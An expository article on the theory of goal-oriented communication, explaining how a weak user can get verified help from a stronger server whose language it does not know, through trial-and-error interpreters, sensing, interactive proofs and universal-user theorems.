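# Using a stronger agent's outputs without understanding them: what trial-and-error feedback can achieve

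## The question and the terms used to ask it

Goal-oriented communication, a topic in theoretical computer science, concerns two parties who have not agreed on a language, one of whom needs the other's help. It began at MIT, where Juba and Sudan (2007) asked in *Universal Semantic Communication I* whether two intelligent beings could communicate meaningfully with no common language or background. Their answer was a qualified yes. The party seeking help can guess what the other's messages mean, act on the guess, check whether this brought it closer to its goal, and guess again if it did not. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) extended the argument from one kind of goal to goals in general in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*.

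Outside the theory, weaker parties also use stronger parties' outputs without understanding them. Chess players adopt moves from engines whose reasons they cannot follow, and a proof-checking program can certify a machine-written proof that no mathematician has understood. The question is when trial and error is enough for this, what resources it takes, and where it fails.

### A cold room with four levers

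Suppose a person sits in a cold room with four unlabelled levers. Two work identical radiators, one opens a window and one runs a ventilator, but the person does not know this. An engineer who knows the heating system, but can see only the room's temperature, sends one word at a time over an intercom. Each word means "turn a particular lever up a notch", in a language the person has never heard.

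There are 24 ways to match the four words to the four levers. The person picks one, follows the engineer's words according to that matching, and watches the thermometer. With a wrong matching, the person may open a window when the engineer has called for heat. If the room is no warmer after half an hour, the person puts the levers back and tries the next matching. Because the two radiators are identical, at least two of the 24 matchings work, so the person will find one after at most 22 failures, without anyone explaining what the words mean.

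The person in this room is the **user**, the party who has a goal and seeks help with it. The engineer is the **server**, the party who can provide that help but whose messages the user cannot read at first. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, the preliminary draft of their work, Juba and Sudan (2007) called the user Bob and the server Alice, and imagined Alice as an extraterrestrial who contacts Bob by radio. The engineer's words are **opaque output**, messages whose meaning the receiver does not know. A "stronger" server need not have more intelligence or computing power than the "weaker" user. Goldreich and colleagues point out that a server with less computing power can still be worth talking to if it can do or observe something that the user cannot.

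Each of the 24 matchings is a simple **interpreter**. In general, an interpreter is a program that translates the user's requests into the server's language and the server's replies into something the user can act on. The person in the cold room never speaks to the engineer, so here the interpreter only has to do the second.

The glance at the thermometer is **sensing**, the user's own check on whether it is making progress towards its goal. In some theories of learning agents, the agent instead receives a score from its environment for what it has done. *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) drops that assumption and lets the agent decide whether it is satisfied. The check can be imperfect. *Compatibility among Diversity*, a 2013 overview by Juba, gives the example of a user who directs a warehouse robot from a distance. If the user's sensors have no clear view of the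 delivery point, they may not detect that the goods have arrived, but the user can clear the obstruction and look again. A sensor that reports goods where there are none does more harm, because the user then stops searching and keeps the wrong interpreter.

Goldreich and colleagues describe the procedure as "try and check". The user lists the possible interpreters, adopts one, acts on what it yields, and drops it once sensing indicates a lack of progress. They concede that readers may find this obvious. They also defend letting the user act before it understands, which looks reckless. A user who waited to be certain of the server's meaning would wait forever, and a false guess does only limited damage as long as the check exposes it. A user with a hunch about the server's language can put the matching interpreter first and lose nothing if the hunch is right.

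The procedure cannot make a useless server useful. If the engineer sends random words, for example, none of the 24 matchings helps. The theory therefore covers only *helpful* servers. A server is helpful if at least one feasible way of dealing with it achieves the goal.

### What the user may fail to understand

"Not understanding" covers at least three different predicaments, and trial and error does not deal equally well with all of them.

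The language may be unknown. In this case, the engineer's words are simple instructions that could be understood with a dictionary. Other examples are a weak computer consulting an all-powerful one that uses a foreign code, a computer connected to a printer whose format it does not know, and a user whose server ignores every message without the right password. Players in signalling games start with no language at all and have to build a code using only rewards. Language models trained on another model's unreadable output mostly belong in this category too.

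The content may be too hard for the user. A chess engine prints its move in ordinary notation, which any club player can read, and a machine-written proof may be in a formal language that mathematicians designed themselves. The user can read the output but doesn't understand why the move is good or how the proof works, and no interpreter in the sense above will supply that understanding. The output may still be checkable, since the player can try the move in a game and a program can verify the proof.

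The user may not know the server's purpose. They may understand every word from the intercom without knowing whether the engineer means to warm the room or to save fuel. Well before 2007, complexity theorists had studied a form of this problem called interactive proofs, in which a weak party questions a powerful one that shares its language but may be lying. Juba and Sudan called their setting the dual of that one. Their Bob has no particular reason to mistrust Alice but starts out unable to understand her. They found that the weaker party can solve exactly the same class of problems whether the obstacle is possible lying or an unknown language. They also required that no Alice, helpful or not, be likely to lead Bob to a wrong answer ("Trust, but check").

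A reliable check thus removes much of the need for trust. A user who can tell whether the room is warmer need not care much about the engineer's motives, at least regarding warmth. The stronger agent's purpose matters most when the weaker party cannot judge the quality of the work. In that case, the work is too hard for the weaker party to understand, and the intention behind it is also unknown.

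### Meaning set aside, and meaning as use

Computer scientists took up these questions only in 2007, although much of their field concerns communication. Goldreich and colleagues attribute the delay to the influence of Claude Shannon, whose mathematical theory of communication (1948) deals with getting a string of symbols intact across a noisy channel. Shannon acknowledged that messages often have meaning, but wrote that "These semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." A telephone line has to carry whatever people say on it. Shannon could set meaning aside because he assumed that both ends had agreed on a code beforehand, so the receiver could use any string that arrived intact.

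Goldreich and colleagues think this was probably the right choice at the time, when noise was by far the larger problem. Engineers have since dealt with noise well enough that communication problems between computers now seem to come more often from misunderstanding. In the lecture slides *Universal Semantic Communication*, Sudan (2009) describes moving a presentation to a new laptop, where the slides came out wrong even though every bit had arrived intact. Juba gives a more expensive example, the Mars Climate Orbiter, which failed because one team's software used imperial units while the other team's software it communicated with expected metric ones, a mismatch that a better channel would not have fixed.

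To bring meaning back in, the theory borrows an account of it from philosophy. In 1925 John Dewey held that communication is a means to an end and that its meaning is exactly the ends people achieve by it. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski had independently reached a similar view a few years earlier, as Dewey later noted. Ludwig Wittgenstein then made the idea central to some of the century's most influential philosophy. In his best-known illustration, the entire language consists of calls such as "slab!" and "brick!", which a builder uses to have an assistant bring those objects. An observer can learn what "slab" means by watching what happens when the builder calls it, because there is no further fact about its meaning to find.

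Wittgenstein called such scenes language games. He used them as simplified pictures, much as a physicist ignores friction, and never gave a general definition of one. Goldreich and colleagues see their contribution as that missing definition, made precise enough to prove results about which goals a user can reach and what resources that takes. On this account, the person who gets the cold room warm has understood the engineer as far as warming the room goes. Juba and Sudan make a similar claim, that when Bob achieves a goal that requires communication, he understands Alice in an operational sense.

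### Lincos, and what it asks of its reader

An older approach to the problem is to design a message that can be understood without outside explanation. The most ambitious attempt is Lincos, short for *lingua cosmica*, a language for radio contact with extraterrestrials that the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published in 1960. Freudenthal meant it to convey mathematics first and then, in his words, "in principle the whole bulk of our knowledge".

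Lorenzo De Piccoli traces the ancestry of Lincos in Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal’s Lincos, Part I* (2026). In 1668 John Wilkins devised a language in which the form of a word gave its definition: *Zi* stood for beasts, *Zip* for rapacious beasts of the cat kind, and *Zipi* for the cat itself. But a reader needed Wilkins's tables to decode the words. Freudenthal wanted a language that a stranger could learn from the transmission alone, and he built it using Giuseppe Peano's logical notation.

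A sender teaches Lincos by example. Juba and Sudan describe a lesson that introduces the sign for "equals", in which the sender transmits one pulse, a new signal, then one pulse. The sender repeats this with five pulses on either side of the signal, then seven, and so on for many lines. The recipient should notice that the quantities always match and conclude that the new signal means equality. Later lessons build on earlier ones until the vocabulary can describe human behaviour.

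This works only for a certain kind of recipient. In *Towards a Cosmic Language*, Freudenthal (1980) explicitly assumed that the recipients resemble humans in their mental faculties and development, though perhaps not in their bodies. Juba and Sudan objected that "humanlike" leaves several assumptions unstated. One is that enough examples will make the intended concept obvious, although Freudenthal gives no general way to tell how many are enough. Another is that the recipient will attach the new signal to that concept rather than another. If a message consists of five pulses, a signal and five more pulses, the signal could mean "repeat" just as well as "equals". A teacher would soon correct a human pupil who made that mistake.

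Lincos can only depict such a teacher, because interstellar distances make an exchange of messages too slow. *Xenology*, an introduction to the study of extraterrestrial life, reproduces a Lincos lesson in which one speaker proposes 1/2 as the value of *x* and another replies *Mal*. The first speaker then proposes 5/2 and gets the reply *Ben*. The listener is supposed to learn the words for "wrong" and "right" by overhearing this, but nobody marks the listener's own answers. By contrast, Juba and Sudan assumed very little about how either party thinks, but they required that the user be able to interact with the server and check the results.

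### Swapped words

Interaction does not guarantee shared meanings either, as Juba and Sudan recognised from the start. They first considered a strict standard of success, under which Alice and Bob must arrive on their own at the same translation rules that a third party who knows both languages would give them. But suppose their rules match the third party's except that some symmetrical pairs of words are swapped, so that Alice takes "left" to mean "right" and "clockwise" to mean "counter-clockwise". Unless something exposes the swap, the conversation will make complete sense to both of them, and Bob will pass every test he has despite being wrong about what Alice means.

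The cold room example has the same flaw. Two of the levers control identical radiators, so a matching that swaps their names heats the room as well as the correct one, and thermometer readings can't distinguish the two. The error is harmless when the goal is to get warm, but it matters if one radiator springs a leak and the engineer sends an instruction about that radiator. Sensing rules out only interpreters whose errors affect the goal being checked, so an interpreter that has served one goal perfectly may fail at the next.

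Juba and Sudan concluded that they had to count any interaction as successful if the user could not distinguish it from a successful one. They saw that this could go too far, because Bob cannot distinguish one silent Alice from another, yet nobody would say that he communicates with either. Asking what Bob hoped to get from the conversation rules out the silent Alice, so they put the goal at the centre of the theory.

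They therefore did not treat success as proof that Bob had learned Alice's language. Juba later argued that learning a partner's codebook is the wrong goal anyway, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that the evidence of how people speak and behave never singles out one correct translation. Experiments with artificial agents support a similar conclusion. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) notes that agents trained together on a task can solve it almost perfectly with codes that look bizarre to people, and argues that good performance is therefore poor evidence of meaningful communication. It proposes a separate requirement, that a message should have similar meanings each time it is used.

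For their evidence, Juba and Sudan instead gave Bob a problem believed to be too hard for him to solve alone, and a way to check an answer. If he then reaches a verified answer with Alice's help, he has gained something from her, whatever he takes her words to mean.

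## A weak computer consulting an all-powerful one in an unknown language

The user brings the server a yes/no question. The user is an ordinary computer with limited time and no knowledge of the server's language. The server can answer every yes/no question, including some that no computer program can settle. In a paper published at the 2008 Symposium on Theory of Computing, Juba and Sudan proved that the user can get correct answers to a very large class of problems called PSPACE, and that no user can reliably get answers to anything harder unless it knows more about the server's language. If the user shared the server's language and trusted the server completely, it could get the answer to any yes/no question.

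### Easy problems, hard problems and PSPACE

A **decision problem** is a yes/no question that can be asked about any input of a given kind, such as "Is this number prime?" or "Can the player to move force a win from this position?" Each number or position is an *instance* of the problem. Juba and Sudan give the example of a user who wants to know whether its computer has a virus.

The user works in *polynomial time*, meaning that it takes at most some fixed power of n steps, where n is the length of the input. This restriction matters a great deal for large inputs. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n is about 10³⁰. The user may also toss coins to decide what to do next. **BPP** is the class of decision problems that a coin-tossing program can solve in polynomial time, with at least a two-thirds chance of the right answer on every instance. The two-thirds is arbitrary, because the user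 can run the program many times and take the majority answer. Computer scientists generally use BPP to model what real computers can solve.

**PSPACE** is the class of decision problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because a program can reuse memory, even a very long computation may need little of it. For example, a program can find out which player can force a win in a board game of limited length by going through every possible line of play, erasing each one before starting the next, though this may take longer than the age of the universe.

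Everything in BPP is also in PSPACE. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger, though no one has proved that it is larger at all. The hardest problems in PSPACE are called *PSPACE-complete*. Every PSPACE problem can be translated efficiently into any one of them, so a server that can solve one PSPACE-complete problem can be used to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Catching a false claim with random questions

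The user cannot solve a PSPACE-complete problem itself, so it needs another way to check the answer it is given. It can use an **interactive proof**, in which a weak *verifier* questions a powerful *prover* about a claim. An honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim with probability at least two-thirds, but no prover can get it to accept a false claim with probability more than one-third.

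Suppose a lamp has two switches and lights up when at least one of them is on. Three of the four settings light the lamp, but a prover claims that all four do. The verifier first turns the question into arithmetic, writing x and y for the two switches, with 0 for off and 1 for on. The expression x + y − xy equals 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is not, so adding it up over all four gives the number of settings that light the lamp.

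The verifier tells the prover to leave x open and add up over y only. The honest reply is x + 1, because the expression equals x when y is 0 and 1 when y is 1. This reply gives 1 for x = 0 and 2 for x = 1, a total of 3, so a prover who claims that the total is 4 must send something else, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 and 3. The verifier then picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 37, and substitutes it for x. A switch can't be set to 37, but the arithmetic still works. The prover's formula gives 75, while adding up the original expression over y gives 37 + 1 = 38, so the verifier rejects the claim. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the verifier would have missed this lie for at most one of the 101 possible choices (here, 0).

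The verifier could have done the count itself with two switches, but 50 switches have more than a quadrillion settings. The method still takes only 50 rounds, because the verifier replaces one switch with a random number in each round. A prover that starts with a false total has to give another false answer in each round to stay consistent with the last one, unless it gets lucky with the verifier's random choice. At the end, the verifier can check the final number itself by evaluating the original expression once.

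Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this technique for counting problems, and Adi Shamir extended it to all of PSPACE. No problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof, so IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, equals PSPACE.

### Which servers count as helpful

Interactive proofs assume a shared language, which the user and server here lack. Juba and Sudan could not require helpful servers to speak a particular language, because that would remove the difficulty they wanted to study.

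Their definition of a helpful server applies the general idea of helpfulness to yes/no questions. Some polynomial-time user strategy must get the right answer from the server on every instance with a probability of at least two-thirds. The same strategy must also work whatever messages the server has already exchanged.

An example in Juba and Sudan shows why the second part is needed. Suppose a server knows every answer but masks each one with a secret random bit. In effect, it tosses a coin each round and gives the true answer on heads and the opposite on tails. Anyone who knew the toss could recover the true answer, so the replies contain the information, but the user sees only a random series of yeses and noes.

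The condition on histories excludes this server, which could otherwise count as helpful. If the server tossed all its coins before the conversation began, one of two simple strategies, believing the reply or reversing it, works in the first round. Neither strategy keeps working in later rounds, where the coin may have come up differently, and no program of finite length can contain an endless list of coin tosses.

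The condition also excludes a server that permanently stops replying after one badly phrased message. A user who searches by trial and error will send many such messages. In the cold room, the person could put the levers back before trying another matching, but the user cannot take back a message. The condition ensures that earlier mistakes do not spoil a later attempt. Juba and Sudan admit that it restricts the class of servers somewhat. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2011) instead states the condition in terms of the server's internal state, requiring the same user strategy to succeed from every state in which the server might start.

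### What a universal user has to guarantee

A universal user for a problem must meet two conditions. *Completeness* requires that, with every helpful server, the user gets the right answer with probability at least two-thirds and its average running time is polynomial in the length of the input. *Soundness* requires that, with any server, helpful or not, the user gives a wrong answer with probability at most one-third.

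Completeness allows the polynomial to differ from server to server, so the user might need about n² steps with one server and n⁹ with another. Juba and Sudan show that no universal user can avoid this variation unless PSPACE equals BPP. If a user always needed at most about n^k steps, for some fixed k, it could be paired with a server that answers a question of length m only if the user adds m^(2k) zeros to the end. In n^k steps, the user could not write the padding for any question longer than √n, so it could consult the server only about much shorter instances than the one it has to solve. The user could solve each of these in the same way, by reducing it to still shorter ones, and so on until they were trivial. The whole calculation would take about n^(2k) steps and would not need the server.

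Soundness requires the user to be safe even with servers it is not required to succeed with. Sudan distinguishes a "paranoid" view, in which a user with an unhelpful server must either answer correctly or say that it does not know, from a "benign" view, in which everyone is helpful and no such protection is needed. The 2007 draft made soundness part of the definition, in keeping with "Trust, but check", and the proof satisfies it without extra work.

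### How the user finds a working interpreter

Juba and Sudan's main theorem is that a universal user exists for every PSPACE-complete problem. Their proof describes this user explicitly. The user tries every possible program in turn as a candidate interpreter and uses an interactive proof to check any answer the candidate produces.

The user doesn't know which program is the right interpreter, or how long that program needs to run. If it gave the first program unlimited time, it might never reach the second. The complexity theorist Leonid Levin had found a way around this in 1973. The user works in phases and brings one new program into play in each phase, while doubling the time limit of every program already on the list:

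| Phase | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2 steps | 1 step | – | – |
| 3 | 4 steps | 2 steps | 1 step | – |
| 4 | 8 steps | 4 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |

Every program eventually gets as much time as it needs. If program 4 is the right one and needs 8 steps, it gets them in phase 7. By the end of that phase, the user has allotted 247 steps in total. The right program for a given server stays at the same place on the list no matter how long the user's questions are, so the search multiplies the running time by a fixed number. That number can be enormous, and even with a more efficient ordering it grows exponentially with the length of the interpreter's description.

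For each program and time limit, the user tests two claims about its instance, that the answer is yes and that the answer is no. PSPACE problems have interactive proofs for both kinds of answer. To test a claim, the user plays the verifier and tries to make the server play the prover:

1. The user works out the verifier's next question to the prover. It breaks the question down so that each reply is a single bit, for example "Is the third digit of your formula a 1?"
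2. Working out the best reply to such a question is itself a PSPACE problem. The user can therefore translate it into another instance of the problem that the server is able to solve.
3. The user runs the candidate interpreter, which exchanges messages with the server and returns a yes or a no for that instance. The user takes this as the prover's reply.
4. When the proof is over, the user notes whether the verifier accepted, and then runs the whole proof again with new coin tosses.

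If the verifier accepts in more than half of these runs, the user gives the answer it was testing and stops. Otherwise, the user tries the other answer or moves on to the next candidate.

The second step requires the user's problem to be PSPACE-complete because the server may be able to solve only that problem, and playing the prover could otherwise require a different skill. Since every PSPACE problem translates into the user's problem, the one skill is enough. The proof also needs the condition on histories, because the user sends the server a great deal of nonsense before reaching the right interpreter. Even the right interpreter may err on one instance in three, so in Juba and Sudan's 2011 version of the proof, the user puts each of the prover's questions to the server several times and takes a majority vote.

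Suppose the user tries a wrong interpreter, such as one that reads the server's "yes" as "no". The interpreter and the server together act as a single prover. An interactive proof protects the verifier against every possible prover, whether the false replies come from malice or mistranslation, so if the claim is false, the proof will almost certainly fail. If the claim is true, the proof will probably fail too, and the user will have wasted some time. There is a small chance that a wrong interpreter will get a true claim accepted, but then the user still has the right answer. Swapping "yes" and "no" affects nearly every step of the check, unlike the swapped radiators in the cold room.

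"Almost certainly" needs some care, because the user may test a huge number of wrong interpreters and each has a small chance of being accepted. Juba and Sudan therefore have the user also solve the problem alone, by brute force, while the search is running. The brute-force calculation takes 2^p steps, where p is some polynomial in n, and the user stops as soon as either method finishes, so the search can test at most about 2^p candidates. For each claim, the user runs the proof n + 18p times and takes the majority result. By a standard bound on majority votes, a false claim wins the majority with probability at most e^(−p) × e^(−n/18). Since e^p is larger than 2^p, the total chance of error over the entire search is still tiny. The brute-force calculation also means that the user eventually stops with the right answer even if the server is useless, though this may take exponentially long.

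### Why no user can get beyond PSPACE

An all-powerful server can solve problems far outside PSPACE, but Juba and Sudan proved that a user who does not know its language can't reliably obtain the answers.

Stating this precisely requires a definition of an unknown language. Suppose a server starts to use a code. If a dictionary translates messages into the code and back in polynomial time, the server that uses the dictionary is a *recoding* of the original one. A class of servers is *semantically closed* if it contains every such recoding of each of its members. For example, if it contains a server that speaks English, it also contains one that speaks English backwards and one that shifts every letter by three places. Under this definition, a recoded server may respond in any way to a message that is not in its code.

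According to the theorem, if a problem is outside PSPACE and every server in a semantically closed class is helpful for it, then each user fails with at least one server in the class.

The proof starts with a user that satisfies both completeness and soundness. With a helpful server, this user finishes in some average number of steps, so the chance that it takes more than six times the average is less than one in six. The proof then replaces the helpful server with one that ignores the truth and sends whatever messages are most likely to make the user finish within that limit. The user still finishes in time with probability more than 5/6. By soundness, it gives a wrong answer with probability at most 1/3, so it gives the right answer in time with probability more than 1/2.

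But this hurried server contributes no knowledge about the problem. A computer could work out the server's messages by going through all the possible short conversations one at a time, reusing the same memory for each. It could then calculate how likely the user is to say yes, and so find the right answer without any server. This takes only a polynomial amount of memory, so the problem must be in PSPACE.

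For a problem outside PSPACE, therefore, any user that succeeds with all helpful servers must be unsound, meaning that some server can mislead it on some instance. That server may not be helpful, but Juba and Sudan build a helpful one from it. On that instance, the user never sends a message longer than some length ℓ. The new server answers messages of up to that length exactly as the misleading server does. If a message begins with ℓ + 1 zeros, the new server ignores the zeros and answers the rest as a helpful server would. A user that adds the zeros can get all the help it needs, so the new server counts as helpful, and it is also a recoding of the helpful server it contains. The original user never sends a message that long, so it receives only misleading replies and gets the instance wrong.

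Computer scientists call this a diagonal argument. It constructs an opponent specific to each user, so modifying a user to cope with one opponent creates a new user, for which the same construction gives another opponent.

The construction also explains why not understanding the server leads to the same limit as not trusting it. The verifier in an interactive proof must allow for lies, so it can rely only on what it can check. A user who does not know the server's language may be sure that the server means well, but any misleading message from a liar could also come from a helpful server in whose language it means something else. The user cannot tell these cases apart, so it too can rely only on what it can check. Sudan concludes that misunderstanding alone is enough to limit what a user can compute through communication.

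The theorem is weaker than it may first seem. Sudan points out in his slides that the argument produces only finitely many mistakes. The specially built server misleads the user with short messages, and a user with a longer instance might well send a string of zeros and find the help. The theorem rules out a user that is right about every instance with every helpful server, but it doesn't show that a user must be wrong often. The server in the proof is also very unusual. It counts as helpful because somebody could get help from it, although it misleads everybody else. Juba and Sudan acknowledge that their notion of an unknown language is broad, but they doubt that its breadth is what limits the user. A user that knows something about the server's language may still do better. At the extreme, a user that knows the server is honest and says "yes" and "no" in English can learn anything.

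Juba and Sudan note that detecting viruses and filtering spam may amount to solving undecidable problems, which no program can solve on every instance. Their theorem suggests that a user who has to guess an outside expert's language cannot rely on that expert for such problems.

The two theorems don't cover problems in PSPACE that are neither easy nor PSPACE-complete, if any exist. A server that can solve such a problem might be unable to prove its answers. Later work settled these cases, and Juba and Sudan summarise the result in their 2011 paper. A universal user exists for a problem exactly when both its yes and no answers have interactive proofs in which the prover only needs to be able to solve that same problem. Sudan gives breaking cryptosystems as one example of a checkable problem to which the method extends.

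### A server that solves only some instances

One criticism Sudan lists is "Who wants to talk to a PSPACE-complete server?" No such server is available, and in their 2009 sequel Juba and Sudan called it unrealistic to assume a server that can solve problems outside BPP. The 2007 draft already included a more modest setting, in which the server is just an experienced problem-solver that has learned some methods that work on some instances and fail on others. The user alone can solve hardly any instances.

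In this setting, every instance with the answer yes has a short *witness*, which is evidence that the user can check efficiently. For example, if the question is whether a school can draw up a timetable with no clashes, such a timetable is a witness. The user faces a long series of instances drawn at random from the same source. A server counts as helpful if some pair of efficient translators, one putting instances into its language and the other turning its replies into witnesses, yields a valid witness at some minimum rate, such as one instance in ten or one in n². The rate must hold regardless of what has happened before.

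The user now learns very little from a single failure. The translators may be wrong, the server may be unable to solve this instance, or no timetable may exist, and the user can never verify a "no". Juba and Sudan therefore have the user judge translators by their record. Each candidate consists of two translators and a guess at the success rate. The user tries the candidate on a batch of instances, counts the valid witnesses, and moves on to the next candidate if the count is less than half what the guessed rate predicts. Wrong translators can't inflate the count, because the user checks every witness.

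Because the server's replies can depend on earlier messages, the server might do well on one batch and badly on the next. The user therefore keeps testing its current pair of translators on every batch and drops the pair when a batch fails. If the replies never depended on earlier messages, testing a pair once would be enough. Between instances, the user has to remember only its place on the list of pairs and a few running totals.

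The proof guarantees that the user will obtain witnesses in the long run, but only at a very low rate. If the right pair of translators is in place N on the list and succeeds on one instance in q, the user is sure of a witness for at least one instance in 4(N + 1)²q². Although this bound is polynomial, it can be weak in practice. If the right pair is tenth on the list and the server solves one instance in ten, the guarantee is one witness per 48,400 instances. This is a worst case, and a user would often do much better.

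Juba and Sudan also considered a server with no more ability than the user. They suggested that the user could send it a program for a function f that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, with an instruction to pick a random x, send f(x), and then send x. The user tries and fails to find x from f(x), but can easily check x once it arrives. Since it is not feasible to find x from f(x), the server must have started with x and computed f, so it understood at least that part of the instruction. The user could then search for an interpreter that makes this exchange work. They remark that the exchange might also serve as a test of intelligence that, unlike Alan Turing's, does not require English. They left the idea for future work and did not prove a theorem about it.

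### What the user has learned

When the search succeeds, the user has a verified answer to its question and a program that extracted the answer from the server. The proof shows only that the answer is correct, and the program may still be a wrong interpreter that happened to work on this instance. Sudan's answer to whether the user has learned the server's language is "Formally No!" and "Functionally Yes!", because otherwise it would be hard to explain how the user solves such hard problems.

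The functional half of that answer depends on the problems really being hard, and no one has proved that PSPACE is larger than BPP. If the two classes are equal, some efficient program solves the user's problem without any server, so the conversation gave the user nothing it could not have worked out alone. Juba and Sudan concede that the user may in that case be fooling itself, and that they cannot rule this out.

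## A computer facing a printer whose format it does not know

However hard PSPACE problems turn out to be, a computer cannot print a document by computation alone. It needs a printer and must send it a file in a format the printer accepts. In his slides, Sudan imagines wanting to print a document on a printer that someone else can already use. He has the same permissions as that person but has not installed the printer, so he has the information but doesn't know how to translate it into the printer's language.

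Goldreich and colleagues use this problem to extend the earlier result beyond computation. Critics of that result had complained that people rarely communicate to compute something. The more general theory replaces the yes/no question with a goal of any kind, and the interactive proof with any check the user can make for itself.

### A referee to define the goal

When the user wants the answer to a yes/no question, success means getting the right answer. Defining success for an arbitrary goal is harder, and Sudan considers three definitions that do not work. A condition on what the user does fails because the user must be free to change its behaviour until something works. A condition on what the server does fails because helpful servers behave in different ways. A condition on the messages between them fails because a file that prints perfectly on one printer comes out as gibberish on another.

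Goldreich and colleagues therefore add a third party, the *world*, which stands for everything outside the user and the server. In each round, every party reads the messages the others sent in the previous round, updates its internal state and sends new messages. A party's *strategy* is the rule it follows to do this, and it may be randomized. The world's strategy also leaves some things unspecified, such as which documents will need printing, and the user must handle every possibility. A *referee* takes the whole sequence of the world's states and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A goal consists of a world strategy and a referee.

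In the simplest printing goal, the world sends the user one bit in each round. One round later the user sends a message to the printer, and one round after that the printer prints a bit. The referee compares each printed bit with the bit the world sent two rounds earlier. Only the printer can print, so the user needs it to achieve the goal.

The referee is a way to define success, and nobody has to build one. The user may never learn the referee's verdict. The referee also stays the same whichever user and server are communicating, so its own language doesn't create another problem of misunderstanding.

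Some goals are impossible even when the user and server understand each other perfectly. For example, no server can help if the user has to predict a coin toss in each round. Goldreich and colleagues set such goals aside and ask how much an unknown language hinders a user who could otherwise succeed.

They distinguish three kinds of goal by what the referee's verdict depends on:

- In a *control-oriented* goal, the verdict depends only on what the server does. Printing is an example, since the user has to get the printer to act.
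- In an *intellectual* goal, the verdict depends only on the messages between the user and the referee. The yes/no questions of the previous section are of this kind, and a user with enough computing power could answer them alone.
- In an *information-gathering* goal, the user has to tell the referee something that depends on what the server can observe. An example is deciding whether to take an umbrella by consulting a weather server. Extra computing power does not help a user who cannot see the weather.

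The list is not meant to be complete, and a single goal can combine several kinds.

### Compact goals

The printing goal never ends, because there is always another document to print. In the 2009 version of their paper, Goldreich and colleagues say they would be happy with a computer that prints an infinite sequence of images and gets all but a finite number right.

A referee who had to wait for the end of an infinite sequence would be of little use to anyone trying to measure progress. Goldreich and colleagues therefore concentrate on **compact** goals, which allow a provisional verdict along the way. Let R be the referee's verdict on the whole run. The goal is compact if there is also a function R′ that looks at the world's current state and returns 1 (all is well), 0 (failure) or ⊥ (no verdict yet), such that R = 1 exactly when two conditions hold:

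1. There is a time T after which R′ never returns 0.
2. For every time t, there is a later time at which R′ returns something other than ⊥.

In other words, R′ must eventually stop reporting failures but must keep giving verdicts. For printing, R′ returns 1 for a correct page, 0 for a spoiled one, and ⊥ while a job is under way. Requiring further verdicts prevents a user from succeeding by starting a job and never finishing it. If a provisional verdict depends on earlier events, the world's state can include a record of them.

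This standard is lenient, because a user that spoils ten million pages and then prints perfectly forever has achieved the goal. *Brief Announcement* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011), a two-page summary of the theory, calls a goal *forgiving* if success remains possible after every finite history.

The server must also allow the user to recover from mistakes. For a compact goal, a server counts as helpful only if some user strategy achieves the goal from every possible starting state of the user, the server and the world. This requirement plays the same role as the condition on histories in the previous section. A printer that one bad file can permanently break is not helpful in this sense, so the theory does not cover mistakes that cannot be undone.

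### Two printers and one missing bit

Even with a helpful server and a forgiving goal, the user may fail if it gets no feedback on how it is doing. Suppose there are two possible printers. One prints each bit as received, and the other prints the opposite bit. Both are helpful, since a user that knows which printer it has can get the bit it wants printed by sending either that bit or its opposite.

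But no single strategy works with both printers if the user gets no feedback. The user cannot tell the printers apart, so it sends the same messages to both. Whatever bit it sends, exactly one of the printers would print the wrong bit. Over infinitely many rounds, at least one printer must therefore print the wrong bit infinitely often.

Goldreich and colleagues then change the example so that, with each new bit to print, the world also sends the user a bit indicating whether the last printed bit was correct. The user starts by sending bits unchanged and switches to sending their opposites if it learns that a bit was printed incorrectly. This strategy works with both printers.

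The extra bit gives the user **sensing**. Formally, a sensing function U′ looks only at the user's own state and returns 1 for "progress" or 0 for "no progress". It belongs to a particular user strategy U, and two properties describe how well it works when U meets a particular server S:

- U′ is *safe* if, with probability 1, U′ returns 0 infinitely often in any run that fails (R = 0).
- U′ is *viable* if, with probability 1, U′ returns 0 only finitely often.

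Safety means that a user who is failing keeps getting negative feedback, and viability means that the negative feedback eventually stops. Both properties must hold whatever state the run starts in. If U′ is safe and viable with S, then U achieves the goal with S, because a failed run would produce endless negative feedback, which viability rules out.

Juba points out that each property is useless without the other. A sensor that always reports success is viable but unsafe, and one that always reports failure is safe but not viable.

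When the user doesn't know which server it has, a strategy's sensing must be safe with every server in the class, because the user will try many strategies that don't suit its server and must be able to notice each time. The sensing only needs to be viable with servers that the strategy suits.

The user can get sensing in several ways. The world may report the provisional verdict R′ after every round, as in the example of the two printers. The user may see the whole state of the world and work out R′ itself, as a person does by looking at the printed page. Or the world may report nothing, so that the user has to get the evidence from the server, as the user in the previous section did with its interactive proof.

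### One strategy for every helpful server

The main theorem of Goldreich and colleagues gives conditions under which there is a universal user, a single strategy that achieves a compact goal with every server in a class. It is enough that a program can generate a list of user strategies in which, for every server in the class, some strategy has a sensing function that is viable with that server and safe with every server in the class.

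The theorem requires a slightly stronger form of viability, in which the complaints stop within a known *grace period*. The user must also be able to work out the sensing function and the grace period for each strategy on the list.

The universal user works through the list U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on. It ignores all complaints during U₁'s grace period, then drops U₁ at the first complaint after that and moves on to U₂, which it treats the same way.

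If the user reaches a strategy whose sensing is viable with the actual server, there are no more complaints after the grace period, so the user never drops that strategy.

Suppose that the user fails to achieve the goal. Safety guarantees that a failed run produces complaints after the grace period, and the user switches strategies at the first of these, so it cannot have stayed with one strategy forever. It must have worked down the list and dropped every strategy it reached, including the one that suits the server. But the user never drops that one, so it cannot have failed.

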